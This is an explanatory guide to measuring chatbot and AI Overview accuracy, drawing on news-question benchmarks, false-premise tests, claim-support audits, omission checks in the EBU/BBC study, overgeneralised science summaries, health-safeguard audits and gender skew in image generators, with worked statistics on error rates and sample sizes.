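Publishing the questions creates another problem because developers may end up training their models on them. Artificial Analysis removed the 600 questions it had published with the first version and now releases a new sample while keeping the rest private. When it tested 86 models in October 2026, their scores on the public and private questions differed by only 0.2 points on average. A clinic writing its own test should also keep some questions off the web.

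### Questions about the day's news

A chatbot that can search should be able to answer questions about events that happened after its training. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this by asking six commercial chatbots about news that the BBC had published the same day. The test ran for 14 days in February 2026 and covered the BBC's services for the United States and Canada, French-speaking Africa, and speakers of Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish. Local journalists staff these services and write their own stories, so the questions were not translations of a single English set.

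Each day, the researchers collected the top 15 articles from each service and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 multiple-choice questions per service, for a total of 2,100. The questions asked for details such as a figure, a place or the exact words of a quotation. Each had five options, and the wrong ones imitated common mistakes, such as a nearby number or a statement attributed to the wrong person. All six systems received the questions at about the same time, with web search switched on.

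| System | Correct, all regions | Correct, false premise | False premise noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 95.6% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Grok 4 | 95.0% | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.7% | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 90.4% | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 85.0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 69.0% | Not tested | Not tested |

The scores for normal questions, in the second column, are high by past standards. Suzgun and colleagues note that on RealTimeQA, an earlier test based on weekly news quizzes, the best systems with retrieval scored about 60 percent in 2022 and just over 80 percent by 2024. Newer models have since overtaken all six systems, so how the systems failed is more useful to someone designing a test today than their exact scores.

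Multiple-choice questions make a system look more accurate than it would be in conversation. With search switched off, the systems still got 51 to 61 percent of the questions about the United States and Canada right, although blind guessing would have given 20 percent. They had some information about many of the continuing stories and could use it to pick a likely option. Suzgun and colleagues therefore took one day's questions in April 2026 and tested the systems with and without the options. Across 850 pairs of responses, accuracy fell from 86.9 percent with the options to about 71 percent without them, so the error rate more than doubled. The drop was 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 13 for Grok 4 and 22 for GPT-4o mini. Three AI graders scored the open answers, and all three agreed on 94.7 percent of them.

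The systems ranked in the same order in both formats, so multiple-choice questions can show which of two chatbots is better at finding news. But a company that wants to know how often its customers will get a wrong answer has to ask open questions.

### When the answer key is a news article

The researchers counted an answer as correct if it matched the BBC article, whether or not the system had found that article. This is a practical standard for new events, but sources can disagree. A Hindi article gave the Indian share of the world's merchant sailors as 7 percent, while English-language maritime sources gave 10 to 12 percent. A system that answered from the English sources was marked wrong. Its answer would have misled someone asking what the article reported, but may have been a good one for someone asking what share of the world's merchant sailors are Indian.

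Suzgun and colleagues call such responses "smart wrong" answers, because the system accurately reports a source that is wrong for the question. They also found problems in the answer key. An article about the border between India and Bangladesh gave its length as 2,500 miles, while the usual figure of 4,096 kilometres matched a different option. Another article gave a figure of "less than C$5m", but the key gave exactly C$5 million. The researchers corrected four clearly defective questions and left the arguable ones unchanged. These cases are too few to change the main results, but they matter more as systems improve. If a system scores 98 percent and 1 percent of the key is wrong, half of the system's apparent errors could be errors in the key.

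Three AI models sorted the 1,497 wrong responses by cause and attributed 71.5 percent to retrieval problems. In 38.8 percent of cases, the system had failed to find enough relevant material, and in another 32.7 percent it had found a source on the right topic but with different details. Only 3.3 percent of the errors came from misreading the correct source. In 8.2 percent, the system replaced what it had found with its own reasoning or prior belief, and in 1.5 percent it dropped or misapplied a qualifier, such as the difference between a "proposed" and an "enacted" law. The other 9.2 percent were formatting failures that would not mislead anyone, because the system had the right information but the scoring program could not read its response.

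The percentages are approximate, since all three classifiers agreed on only 54.5 percent of the errors. The researchers also showed the importance of retrieval by switching off search, which lowered accuracy on the questions about the United States and Canada by 31 to 46 percentage points. Grok 4's errors rose from 0.8 to 12.2 a day, out of 25 questions. If an organisation tests a model without search and then deploys it with search, or the other way round, the test results may not reflect the accuracy of the deployed model.

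Links in an answer were a poor sign that it was accurate. Of the six systems tested, GPT-5 cited at least one page in 97.8 percent of its responses but ranked fifth in accuracy, while Gemini 3 Pro cited at least one in 84.7 percent and ranked third. With so few systems, the study could not rule out a weak relationship between citing pages and accuracy, but its results do not justify counting links instead of checking them.

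### An average can hide a weak language

Accuracy was between 88.9 and 91.3 percent for five of the six BBC services but 79.3 percent for Hindi, the language in which every system did worst. A Hindi speaker would have met about twice as many errors as a user of the other services. Among the languages tested, only Hindi showed this weakness, since accuracy in French, Arabic, Russian and Turkish was within 2.4 points of accuracy in English.

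Although the systems wrote fluent Hindi, Suzgun and colleagues trace most of the problem to search. For Hindi questions, the systems cited English Wikipedia more often than any other source, including Hindi news outlets. An English page may give different figures for the same event, or leave out a village official whose words the question was about.

Some of the gap has other causes. BBC Hindi publishes more stories about local affairs, transport and education, and the systems answered less accurately on these topics in every region. Comparing questions on the same topic narrowed the gap but did not close it. The researchers also sent all their questions from servers in the United States, which may have moved English pages up the search results. Someone asking from Delhi might get more accurate answers, so a test meant to represent users there should send its questions from India.

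The 88 percent average depends on the test's design, in which each service supplied the same number of questions. If half the questions had been in Hindi, the average would have been about 85 percent. Testers should report results separately for each language or group of users, and weight any overall figure by each group's share of the people who will use the system.

### Questions built on a mistake

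People often misremember what they ask about, so Suzgun and colleagues tested how the systems handle a false premise, an untrue assumption built into the question. They altered one detail in questions about the United States and Canada. One BBC story described the nine people who died in an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The altered question asked who the six survivors were, and one option repeated the article's description of the dead. Another question attributed one organisation's figure of 53 percent to a different organisation. Each question had a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer".

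The four systems in this part of the study scored between 88 and 96 percent on normal questions from the same region. On the altered questions, Grok 4 scored 70 percent and GPT-5 scored 19 percent, close to the 16.7 percent expected from random guessing. GPT-5 accepted the false premise 64 percent of the time.

Identifying a false premise and choosing the right answer were partly separate skills. Grok 4 explicitly identified only 59 percent of the false premises but often found the true facts anyway, while Claude 4.5 Sonnet identified 78 percent but frequently chose a wrong option. Claude's score of 46 percent may make it look more misleading than it would be in a real conversation, where pointing out the mistake would give the user a reason to doubt the rest of the answer. But the user has to see that warning, and the researchers looked for it in the system's reasoning, which chatbots may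 summarise or hide. A test of a deployed product should therefore score the visible answer for both accuracy and whether it corrects the user.

These results come from 100 questions per system, all in English and all altered by the same method to include a mistake that is hard to spot. They do not give the error rate for ordinary questions, because the study did not measure how often real users make such mistakes. If 5 percent of questions contained one, GPT-5's accuracy on North American news would fall from 88 percent to about 84.6 percent. The overall score would change little despite a very high failure rate for the users who most needed correcting.

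### Checking claims against the cited pages

Unlike the news study, which started from known answers, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery started from the statements in Google's AI Overviews for popular searches. Over 40 days in March and April 2026, they ran 55,393 trending searches from Google's lists, in 19 categories from health to sport. Each search used a browser with no history, on a server in Virginia. An AI Overview appeared for 13.7 percent of all the searches and for 64.7 percent of those phrased as questions.

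The researchers broke the Overviews into 98,020 atomic claims, statements small enough to check one at a time, and compared each with the pages that the Overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0 percent of the claims. They conflicted with 4.1 percent and did not address another 7.0 percent (the figures don't add up exactly because of rounding). Google says that AI Overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might", because the model writes from pages it has retrieved. The unsupported rate is much lower than the 50 to 90 percent in the evaluation of other systems, but it shows that retrieval does not guarantee that a summary follows its sources.

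An unsupported claim may still be true. If an Overview gives the upper limits for ALT, a liver enzyme, as 40 for men and 32 for women, but links to a page that lists only the women's limit, the men's limit is unsupported even if it is right. The 7.0 percent also includes claims that were missing from the text the researchers' software could retrieve. The information might be in a picture or behind a paywall, or the page might have changed after Google read it. The 4.1 percent is more worrying, although the error could be in the cited page.

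A cited source can support a summary that is false, as with the April Fool's story about bees powering computers. Checking the links shows whether they support the summary, but finding out whether the summary is true requires an independent standard, such as an expert or an official record.

The rate per claim also understates how often a reader will meet a problem, because an answer contains many claims. If each claim has an 11 percent chance of being unsupported and the chances are independent, the probability that an answer with ten claims contains at least one is

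1 − (1 − 0.11)^10 = 1 − 0.89^10 ≈ 0.69

About 69 percent of answers with ten claims would have at least one unsupported claim. By the same calculation, about 34 percent (1 − 0.959^10) would have at least one contradicted claim. Ten claims is a realistic length, since the average Overview had about 13 if the researchers broke down every one they collected.

The figure of 69 percent assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely. A search that returns the wrong pages may spoil a whole answer and leave the next one unaffected. If the errors were as concentrated as possible, 11 percent of the answers would contain only unsupported claims and the rest would contain none. If they were spread evenly, every ten-claim answer would have at least one, since the average is 1.1. The 69 percent is therefore an illustration, and finding the actual share would require counting the answers that contain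 an unsupported claim.

The same set of outputs can produce very different headlines. Under the assumption of independence, a critic could report that 69 percent of AI Overviews contain an unsupported claim, while a defender could reply that the Overviews' own sources contradict only 4.1 percent of claims. The gap widens if testers use a combined criterion, under which an answer fails if it contains a false statement, cites a weak source or leaves out an important caveat. This can be useful because any of these faults may mislead a reader. But the result is not an error rate in the ordinary sense, and testers should publish the count for each fault beside the total.

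### Comparing AI answers with ordinary search

A failure rate is more informative when compared with the rate for whatever people would otherwise use. The evidence comparing AI Overviews with ordinary search results is mixed. Xu and colleagues found that the websites cited in the Overviews were, on average, more credible than those on the first page of ordinary results for the same search. An earlier study by Aral and colleagues found the opposite. It sorted websites into broad categories of credibility and used a fixed set of searches, whereas Xu and colleagues scored each site numerically and used searches that were popular at the time. Numerical scores can distinguish a careful newspaper from a partisan one in the same category, which is a reason to prefer the newer result. The Overviews may also have changed between the two studies.

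Xu and colleagues found that the credibility of an Overview's sources was largely unrelated to how well they supported its claims, so a summary of an excellent website may still misstate it. Nearly 30 percent of the websites cited in Overviews did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. A reader who skips the Overview may therefore see different evidence and must interpret it alone.

Neither comparison of websites measured what people conclude after reading. Ordinary search can also mislead people who find a bad page or read a good one too quickly. The news study might have compared chatbots with people using a search engine, but Suzgun and colleagues could not organise participants quickly enough to answer the same questions on the same day. To find out whether a chatbot is an improvement on ordinary search, a tester could randomly assign people to one or the other, give both groups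 the same questions and mark their final answers.

### Turning a rate into a number of errors

*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (The Deep View, 2026) reports that an analysis by the AI start-up Oumi, commissioned by the New York Times, found Google's AI Overviews accurate about 90 percent of the time. The newspaper estimated that, at this rate, they give tens of millions of wrong answers every hour. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, argued that this scale is more worrying than the accuracy rate.

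Google handles over five trillion searches a year, or about 570 million an hour, and 10 percent of that is 57 million. This calculation assumes that every search produces an AI Overview, which The Deep View points out is not the case. If Overviews appeared for 13.7 percent of searches, as they did in the study of trending searches, the estimate would fall to about 8 million an hour. That estimate is also rough, because trending searches in the United States may not resemble all searches worldwide, and the questions Oumi used may have been harder or easier than what people usually ask.

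If 10 percent of 78 million Overviews an hour are wrong, about 70 million are still right, so counting the errors doesn't establish whether people would have done better without Overviews. Large totals are most useful for deciding how much effort to put into addressing an error. A fault that affects one answer in a million would rarely come up in a clinic's chatbot, but on Google it could reach dozens of people every hour.

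### How many questions a test needs

Chance affects every score. For a test with n independent questions and a measured accuracy of p, the usual 95 percent margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 46 percent of 100 false-premise questions right, so its margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way. Gemini 3 Pro's 55 percent is too close to show a clear difference. GPT-5's 19 percent is far enough below both that chance is unlikely to explain the gap. In the main test of 2,100 questions, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 were 0.6 points apart, which is less than the margin of error of just under 1 point for each. Suzgun and colleagues give another reason to be cautious about that difference, because Gemini 3 Flash wrote the questions and may have found its own phrasing easier.

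Each group the tester wants to judge has its own margin of error. Every system answered 350 questions in Hindi, so a score of 79 percent has a margin of about 4 points. A test of that size can detect a gap of 10 points for an individual system, but not one of 2 points. Adding a new question helps more than repeating an old one, because a system that lacks a fact will often fail each time. Repetition is still useful for checking whether a system's answers to the same question vary.

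Finding rare but dangerous errors requires larger tests. If a chatbot recommends a harmful dose in 1 percent of its answers, a test of 100 questions has a 37 percent chance of finding no such error. A 95 percent chance of finding at least one takes about 300 questions. If a clinic tests 300 questions that resemble what its patients ask and finds no dangerous answers, it can be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1 percent, but not that it is zero.

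The result may also become outdated, because companies can update a model, its search index or its safety filters without changing the product's name. Suzgun and colleagues limit their findings to the versions available in those two weeks of February. A clinic that keeps its questions and scoring rules can repeat the test after an update to see whether the answers have become better or worse.

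## Checking what an answer leaves out

An answer can take correct figures from a good source and still mislead. In spring 2025, VRT, a public broadcaster in Belgium, asked ChatGPT whether climate change was getting better. ChatGPT replied that climate change had intensified 25 of "the 219 analyzed extreme weather events in 2024", which suggests that climate change made no difference to most of them. According to the article ChatGPT cited, the research group World Weather Attribution had recorded 219 weather disasters but had enough information to investigate only 29 in detail. It found that climate change had intensified 25 of those 29.

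The example comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public service broadcasters. Journalists in the study scored chatbots' answers to questions about the news.

Omissions are harder to check than errors because there is no statement to compare with the truth. Every answer also leaves out nearly everything known about its subject, so the checker must first decide what the reader needed, which depends on who is reading and what they will do with the answer. A climate scientist would probably guess that nobody had studied all 219 disasters, but most people would not. Checking figures against the cited page is little help, because 219 and 25 both appear there.

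According to the toolkit that accompanies the study (EBU, 2025), an answer should include all the relevant information it needs "to be informative and not misleading". That is a sensible goal, but the checker still has to work out what is relevant.

### A procedure for finding omissions

The checker can start by listing five kinds of detail in the source, preferably before reading the chatbot's answer, since a fluent answer can make its own selection of facts seem natural. The study and its toolkit include a failure of each kind:

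- **Conditions** are the people, places or circumstances a claim applies to. ChatGPT gave seven as the number of bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", but that was the figure for the UK alone.
- **Date** is when the claim was true. Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot, wrote that a bird flu vaccine trial "is underway in Oxford" and cited a BBC article from 2006.
- **Attribution** is who makes the claim. Copilot presented the White House's account of how it had calculated tariffs as fact, although several economists had refuted it.
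- **Uncertainty** is how sure the source is. After the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar, the United States Geological Survey's model gave a 35 percent probability of between 10,000 and 100,000 deaths. Google's Gemini reported that the agency thought the toll "could exceed 10,000" and left out the probability.
- **Disagreement** is any dispute about the claim. Copilot used an article about a radio debate on China's exports but gave only one of the two opposing views.

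The EBU and BBC count some omissions as accuracy errors, because a true statement often becomes false when it loses a condition or a date.

Next, the checker marks each item as kept, weakened or missing in the chatbot's answer. Finally, the checker writes down what a reader would conclude from the answer alone, puts the missing item back, and sees whether the conclusion changes. The table shows this for the sentence about weather disasters.

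| Item | In the source passage | In ChatGPT's sentence | Does restoring it change the conclusion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions | The finding covers only the 29 disasters investigated in detail | Missing | Yes: 25 of 219 is 11 percent, but 25 of 29 is 86 percent |
| Date | None given | 2024 | No |
| Attribution | World Weather Attribution | Missing | Probably not, though it would help someone check |
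| Uncertainty | Too little information about the other 190 | Missing | Yes: climate change may have intensified many of them |
| Disagreement | None given | None | No |

The 86 percent doesn't apply to all 219 disasters either. Climate change could have intensified as few as 25 of them or, if it affected all 190 that nobody investigated, as many as 215. An accurate summary needs only one more clause: "Researchers could investigate 29 of the year's 219 recorded disasters in detail, and climate change had intensified 25 of those." The word "analyzed" in the English translation is also false, so a careful accuracy check might have caught this answer too.

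A tester who repeats this over many answers should count the answers with at least one omission that changes the conclusion. The share of details kept is a poor substitute, because an answer can include nine out of ten details and still omit the one that matters.

A list of facts an answer should include cannot reveal what the cited source leaves out if the list is drawn from that source. When the Belgian broadcaster RTBF asked how long Vladimir Putin had been president, Gemini relied on two Kremlin pages and one from a Russian embassy. RTBF's journalist pointed out that these pages did not mention the two constitutional changes that had made such a long presidency possible. Copilot described the recovery of the sunken yacht Bayesian without mentioning that a diver's death during the preparations, almost a month earlier, had caused a long delay. Finding such gaps takes a second list from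 someone who knows the subject. Having two people make their lists separately also helps, because any differences will show where the standard for what to include is unclear.

### How journalists scored news answers

In the EBU and BBC study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, they asked each assistant the same 30 questions, taken from real searches. ChatGPT ran GPT-4o and Gemini ran Gemini 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity used default models that users could not change.

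271 journalists rated 2,709 answers to these questions and another 353 to questions about local and national news. They did not know which assistant had written each answer. For each criterion, they could choose "no issues", "some issues", "significant issues" or "don't know". An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. The table covers the 30 shared questions, and some of the figures for individual assistants come from the study's raw counts.

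| Criterion | Significant issues, all assistants | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Sourcing: do the cited sources support the claims? | 31% | 15% (Copilot, Perplexity) to 72% (Gemini) |
| Accuracy, including direct quotes | 20% | 18% to 22% |
| Context: could a non-expert understand the answer? | 14% | 10% (ChatGPT, Perplexity) to 23% (Copilot) |
| Opinion versus fact: is it clear which is which? | 6% | 6% to 8% |
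| Editorialising: does the answer add opinions that seem to be the broadcaster's? | 6% of answers that used its content | 3% (Copilot) to 11% (Gemini) |
| Any of these | 45% | 30% (Perplexity) to 76% (Gemini) |

The 45 percent figure attracted the most attention, but Gemini's sourcing contributed a lot to it. Every question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible. Gemini often responded with phrases such as "according to RTVE" but no link, and the EBU and BBC suggest that the request may have caused this. Few ordinary users write such a request, so they may see the problem less often. But the answers could also have been better than usual, because many broadcasters normally block AI assistants from reading their sites and lifted the blocks while they collected the answers.

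The share of answers found to lack context depends heavily on how serious an omission has to be to count. Significant problems affected 14 percent of answers, but the figure rises to 45 percent in the raw counts when minor ones are included.

Copilot had the most trouble with context, probably because its answers were the shortest, as the Swedish broadcaster SVT suggested. When asked whether people should worry about bird flu, it called the spread among mammals "worrying" but did not explain how the virus spreads or whether people might catch it. Brevity was not the only cause, however. When the Lithuanian broadcaster LRT asked how Donald Trump had calculated his tariffs, Copilot left out the calculation but mentioned that Brexit had helped the United Kingdom avoid the tariffs on the European Union.

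Individual broadcasters found significant context problems in 4 to 24 percent of answers, but each rated only about 120 answers to the shared questions. If the true rate were 14 percent everywhere, chance would put most broadcasters between 8 and 20 percent, so some of the remaining variation probably reflects differences in language, available sources or how strict the journalists were. The project teams rechecked every issue that a journalist had marked as significant, which would remove false alarms but would not find omissions the journalist had missed.

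The study did not apply the same scoring to summaries written by people, so it cannot show whether a short newspaper explainer would leave out less than a chatbot. The broadcasters also have an interest in how AI companies use their work, although hiding the assistants' names prevented the journalists from favouring one product over another.

### Signs of improvement

The BBC had run a similar test on the same four assistants in December 2024, which allows a limited comparison. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51 to 37 percent. Accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, context problems from 22 to 13 percent, and confusion of opinion with fact from 12 to 3 percent.

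The BBC rated 362 answers in the earlier round and 237 in the later one, enough that chance is unlikely to explain the whole fall in context problems. Most of that fall came from Gemini, whose rate dropped from 36 to 5 percent, while the rates for Copilot and Perplexity hardly changed. But that 5 percent is only about three answers, and Gemini's rate across all the broadcasters was 13 percent.

The two tests also differed in difficulty. The later one involved 22 broadcasters, so its questions had to be chosen further in advance. It therefore probably had fewer questions about stories that were still changing, which are hard for assistants to answer. But the earlier test used paid or business versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity, while the later one used free versions. The answers probably did improve, but these figures show only roughly how much.

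No later round seems to have appeared. At a United Nations side event in July 2026, the EBU was still calling for accountability from AI companies, and Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) cites the October 2025 results in support. Companies have since released much stronger models, so the percentages describe the free assistants of mid-2025. The scoring method can still be used to test current systems.

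### Research findings that lose their limits

Summaries of research often leave out the conditions under which a finding holds. Suppose a drug is tested in a trial of 60 men with fatty liver disease and lowers the liver enzyme ALT in 40 of them. If the result is summarized as "the drug lowers ALT," women and people with other liver diseases may expect a benefit that the trial did not show. Men with fatty liver disease may also expect the drug to work for them, unaware that ALT did not fall in a third of the participants.

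*Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, *Royal Society Open Science*, 2025) measured how often models' summaries of scientific texts make broader claims than the originals. It tested 4,900 summaries from ten models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and LLaMA. Most of the models overgeneralised even when the prompt explicitly asked for accuracy. DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and LLaMA 3.3 70B did so in 26 to 73 percent of cases.

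Live Science's *AI chatbots oversimplify scientific studies and gloss over critical details* reports that models were about twice as likely to overgeneralise when asked for accuracy as when asked for a simple summary. A general instruction to be accurate is evidently not a safeguard, but a prompt that names the details to keep, such as the participants and the dose, might work better.

Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries with summaries written by people and found an odds ratio of 4.85, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 3.06 to 7.70. News coverage turned this into "five times more likely", which is not quite the same. Odds are the share of summaries that overgeneralise divided by the share that don't. If 10 percent of the human summaries overgeneralised (an invented figure), their odds would be 0.1/0.9, or 0.11. Multiplying by 4.85 gives odds of 0.54 for the models,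 which corresponds to

0.54/(1 + 0.54) ≈ 35 percent

The models would then overgeneralise three and a half times as often as people, rather than five times, which is still a large difference. However, as PsyPost notes, experts wrote the human summaries, which may not resemble those written for the general public. A chatbot could overgeneralise more often than these experts but no more often than the press releases or news stories that patients would otherwise read.

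Newer models in the study tended to overgeneralise more than older ones, so general progress may not fix the problem. The study can't show whether the trend continued, because developers have since replaced all of these models, and nobody seems to have repeated it on models from 2026. A tester could do so with a few dozen papers, checking whether each summary keeps the sample, the size of the effect and any stated limits.

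Scientists often write in general terms, which makes summaries of their work harder to check. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025), in *Generics in science communication*, give the example "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which doesn't specify how many people benefit or which ones. They found that scientists, laypeople and language models interpret such sentences differently. A chatbot that repeats that sentence from a paper has not broadened the claim, but a patient may still take it to mean more than the scientists intended. Comparing the summary with the paper won't reveal this, so the checker also has to consider the intended reader.

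### Warnings that are missing or come too late

Leaving a single condition out of a health answer can matter a great deal. For example, in January 2026 Google removed an AI Overview on liver blood tests that gave normal ranges without accounting for the patient's sex or age. Gregory (2026), in *Google ditches some AI health summaries after experts' alarm*, reports that experts called the information "dangerous" and "alarming" because people with serious liver disease might think they were healthy.

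The Overview left out that the normal range differs between groups of patients. Including this would change the conclusion of anyone whose result was normal for one group and high for another. The Overview could have told readers to use the range printed on their own laboratory report, without listing a separate range for every kind of patient.

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, looked for missing warnings on a larger scale. They took 1,508 queries about baby care and pregnancy from a public collection of real searches and entered them into Google. AI Overviews appeared for 84 percent of the queries and featured snippets, passages that Google copies from a single web page, for 33 percent. They then rated the answers by hand.

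They judged 97 percent of the Overviews relevant to the question, but only 11 percent contained any medical safeguard. Checking relevance alone would have missed the lack of safeguards. Featured snippets, the older feature, did slightly worse on both measures, at 89 percent for relevance and 7 percent for safeguards.

The 89 percent of Overviews without safeguards did not necessarily mislead anyone. A parent who asks when babies start to smile may not need a warning, whereas someone who asks whether a medicine is safe in pregnancy probably does. Hu and colleagues found that the share of Overviews with safeguards varied by type of question. To estimate harm, though, a tester would have to decide which questions called for a warning and calculate the rate for those alone. The warning should also fit the question. Adding "Consult your doctor" to every answer would bring the score to 100 percent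 without telling a pregnant woman which medicine to avoid.

When an Overview and a snippet appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent in 33 percent of cases. Some of these conflicts may be plain errors. In others, each answer may be right under a condition that it doesn't mention, such as the baby's age. Conflicts like these give a tester an easy way to find missing conditions, by asking what would have to be true for both answers to be correct. Reassuringly, the audit found no sign that Overviews became more positive or negative to match the wording of the question, which would have been another way of leaving out half the evidence.

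A more recent audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), scored accuracy and completeness separately, using criteria written by physicians. In the audit, Overviews on health questions earned 54.2 percent of the available points for accuracy but only 21.6 percent for completeness, which includes caveats and symptoms that call for urgent care.

Sometimes a chatbot puts a caveat where few readers will reach it. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda*, a 2026 NPR test, used false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran. Researchers asked chatbots whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers treated in French hospitals had stayed in France illegally. Meta AI replied that the claim came from a report in the French magazine Le Point, but the magazine had published no such report. Pro-Russian websites and Russian state media had spread a video that impersonated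 it. Meta AI did not mention until its sixth paragraph, under the heading "Context & caveats", that it could not find official confirmation from France or Ukraine. It repeated this at the end.

A checker who asks only whether the answer contains a caveat would pass it, but the caveat's position and strength also matter. Moving this one to the top would have helped, but writing that the report had no official confirmation "yet" is much weaker than writing that it was fake. Morgan Wack, who studies digital political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that such caveats are better than nothing, but doubted that they excuse an answer that makes people scroll through repeated disinformation first.

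NPR's reviewers asked whether the beginning of an answer was direct and accurate, whether the body contained any accurate analysis of the claim or its sources, and whether the answer reached the right conclusion. An answer that met all three criteria counted as a successful debunking, which chatbots achieved about three-quarters of the time. NPR classed mixed answers as "muddled", a kind of failure, but left them out when it compared chatbots' failures with those of search engines. Google objected that many of the "failed" answers gave useful context and links. Reporting muddled answers separately lets readers decide how much a late caveat should count.

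### When an omission becomes misrepresentation

A summary has to leave things out to be useful. In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch responds to Peters and Chin-Yee that what counts as a mistake depends on what the summary is for. A researcher deciding which of 50 papers to open can manage with "the drug lowers ALT" because the details are a click away, but a patient deciding whether to ask for the drug needs more than that.

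Grawitch is right that there is no fixed list of details that every summary must include, but omissions are not just a matter of taste. An omission misrepresents the subject if restoring the missing detail would change what the intended reader concludes or does, and nothing in the answer alerts them to the gap. By this standard, an answer that names the three host countries of the 2026 World Cup can leave out the stadiums. ChatGPT's sentence about the weather disasters can leave out the research group's name, but not the fact that the group investigated only 29 of them. Peters told Live Science that a generalisation can seem helpful "until you realize it's changed the meaning of the original research".

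The EBU toolkit treats irrelevant material as a context failure, as it does omissions, because too many caveats can bury the one that matters. A developer could also pass a simple omission test by attaching every possible warning to every answer. Under the toolkit, an answer also fails if it leaves out an important view or presents a weak view as the equal of a strong one, so adding an opposing quotation does not always make an answer fairer.

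The hardest part is deciding which reader to judge the answer for, since a public chatbot gives the same kind of answer to a liver specialist and a worried patient. The EBU and BBC asked their journalists to judge for a non-expert, which makes sense for any service open to everyone. A hospital testing a tool for its own doctors could assume more knowledge, as long as it states this assumption with its results.

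If checkers still disagree about whether a missing detail matters, they can run a test with people the system is meant to serve. Half read the original answer, half read it with the detail added, and everyone explains what they conclude and what they would do next. In the weather disasters example, checkers could ask both groups whether climate change intensified most of the disasters that researchers were able to investigate. If the group that read the original answer says no and the other group says yes, the omission was misleading.

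## Testing how people, groups and places are portrayed

A checker can find a missing caveat by reading one answer, but usually needs many outputs and something to compare them with to find a skewed portrayal, such as a hundred liver patients who are all middle-aged men.

### Counting who appears

The standard test uses a neutral prompt, which names a job or a place without mentioning anyone's sex, race or age. The system answers the prompt many times, and a person or a program records who appears in the answers. The tester then compares each group's share with a baseline, such as its share of the real workforce.

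Gupta and Brown (2026), in *Newer Is Not Fairer*, ran this test on four versions of Stable Diffusion, a family of image generators that anyone can download. They generated 8,000 images of people in 20 occupations, using five wordings for each occupation, such as "a photo of a nurse" and "a headshot of a nurse". DeepFace, a face analysis program, labelled each person as a man or a woman. One of the researchers checked 50 images by eye and agreed with 48 of the labels, so the labels are accurate enough to detect large differences but not small ones.

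Men appeared in 76.4 percent of the images, but they make up about half of the US workforce on average across the same 20 occupations. Newer versions were not consistently closer to the workforce figure. The share of men was 77 percent in the oldest version, 81 percent in a later one called SDXL, and 70 percent in the newest.

### Measuring amplification

Stereotype amplification means that the skew in the outputs is larger than the skew in the real world or in the training data. One way to measure it is to compare how far each lies from an even split:

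amplification ratio = (% men in images − 50) / (% men in baseline − 50)

A ratio of 1 means that the images are as skewed as the baseline. Above 1 they exaggerate the skew, between 0 and 1 they weaken it, and below 0 they reverse it. In the official US figures that Gupta and Brown used, 78 percent of programmers are men. SDXL drew men in 97 percent of its programmer images, so the ratio is

(97 − 50) / (78 − 50) = 47/28 ≈ 1.7

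The other ratios in the table come from the same data.

| Occupation | Men in US workforce | Men in SDXL's images | Amplification ratio | Effect on the real skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Construction worker | 96% | 97% | 1.0 | Matches it |
| Programmer | 78% | 97% | 1.7 | Exaggerates it |
| Nurse | 13% | 40% | 0.3 | Weakens it |
| Hair stylist | 8% | 69% | −0.5 | Reverses it |

SDXL amplified the stereotype only for programmers. Nurses and hair stylists are mostly women, but SDXL drew a larger share of men in those jobs than there is in reality. Its main fault is that it tends to draw men whatever the job. The other versions also did this to some degree. Across all four, men appeared in 57.6 percent of the images for ten occupations that Gupta and Brown classed as historically female.

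The ratio becomes unstable when the baseline is close to an even split. Men are 52 percent of scientists in the US figures and 82 to 99 percent of the scientists in the images, depending on the version, which gives ratios from 16 to 24.5. A baseline of 51 percent would double these ratios, and a baseline of 50 percent would make them impossible to calculate. Gupta and Brown instead report the plain difference, which is 30 to 47 percentage points for scientists, and a tester would do well to publish both measures.

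### Choosing the baseline

The figure for scientists covers several fields. Women are about 20 percent of physicists and 75 percent of psychologists. Suppose a model draws men in 82 percent of its images of scientists. For the same images, its amplification ratio is 16 against all scientists, 1.1 against physicists and −1.3 against psychologists. The prompt doesn't specify which field the user had in mind.

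Better statistics would help with that problem, but they can't determine what a picture ought to show. The workforce is a sensible baseline for a textbook about what a job looks like today, but it makes present hiring the standard. If employers have kept women out of a trade, a generator that also leaves them out of its pictures gets a perfect score, and SDXL nearly gets one for construction workers.

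Equal shares for each group would suit a careers poster meant to show that anyone can apply, but would misrepresent the workforce on most building sites. Splitting images equally between two sexes is simple. For racial groups, the tester must first decide which groups to count, and each group's share depends on how many there are. A very small group would also appear as often as a very large one.

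For a prompt such as "a person", the natural baseline is the population, which could be that of the user's country or the world. Comparing outputs with the training data shows only whether the model adds to the skew it learned, which a developer needs to know to find the fault. But a model can copy its training data exactly and still give a false picture, and outsiders can rarely make the comparison because companies keep the data secret.

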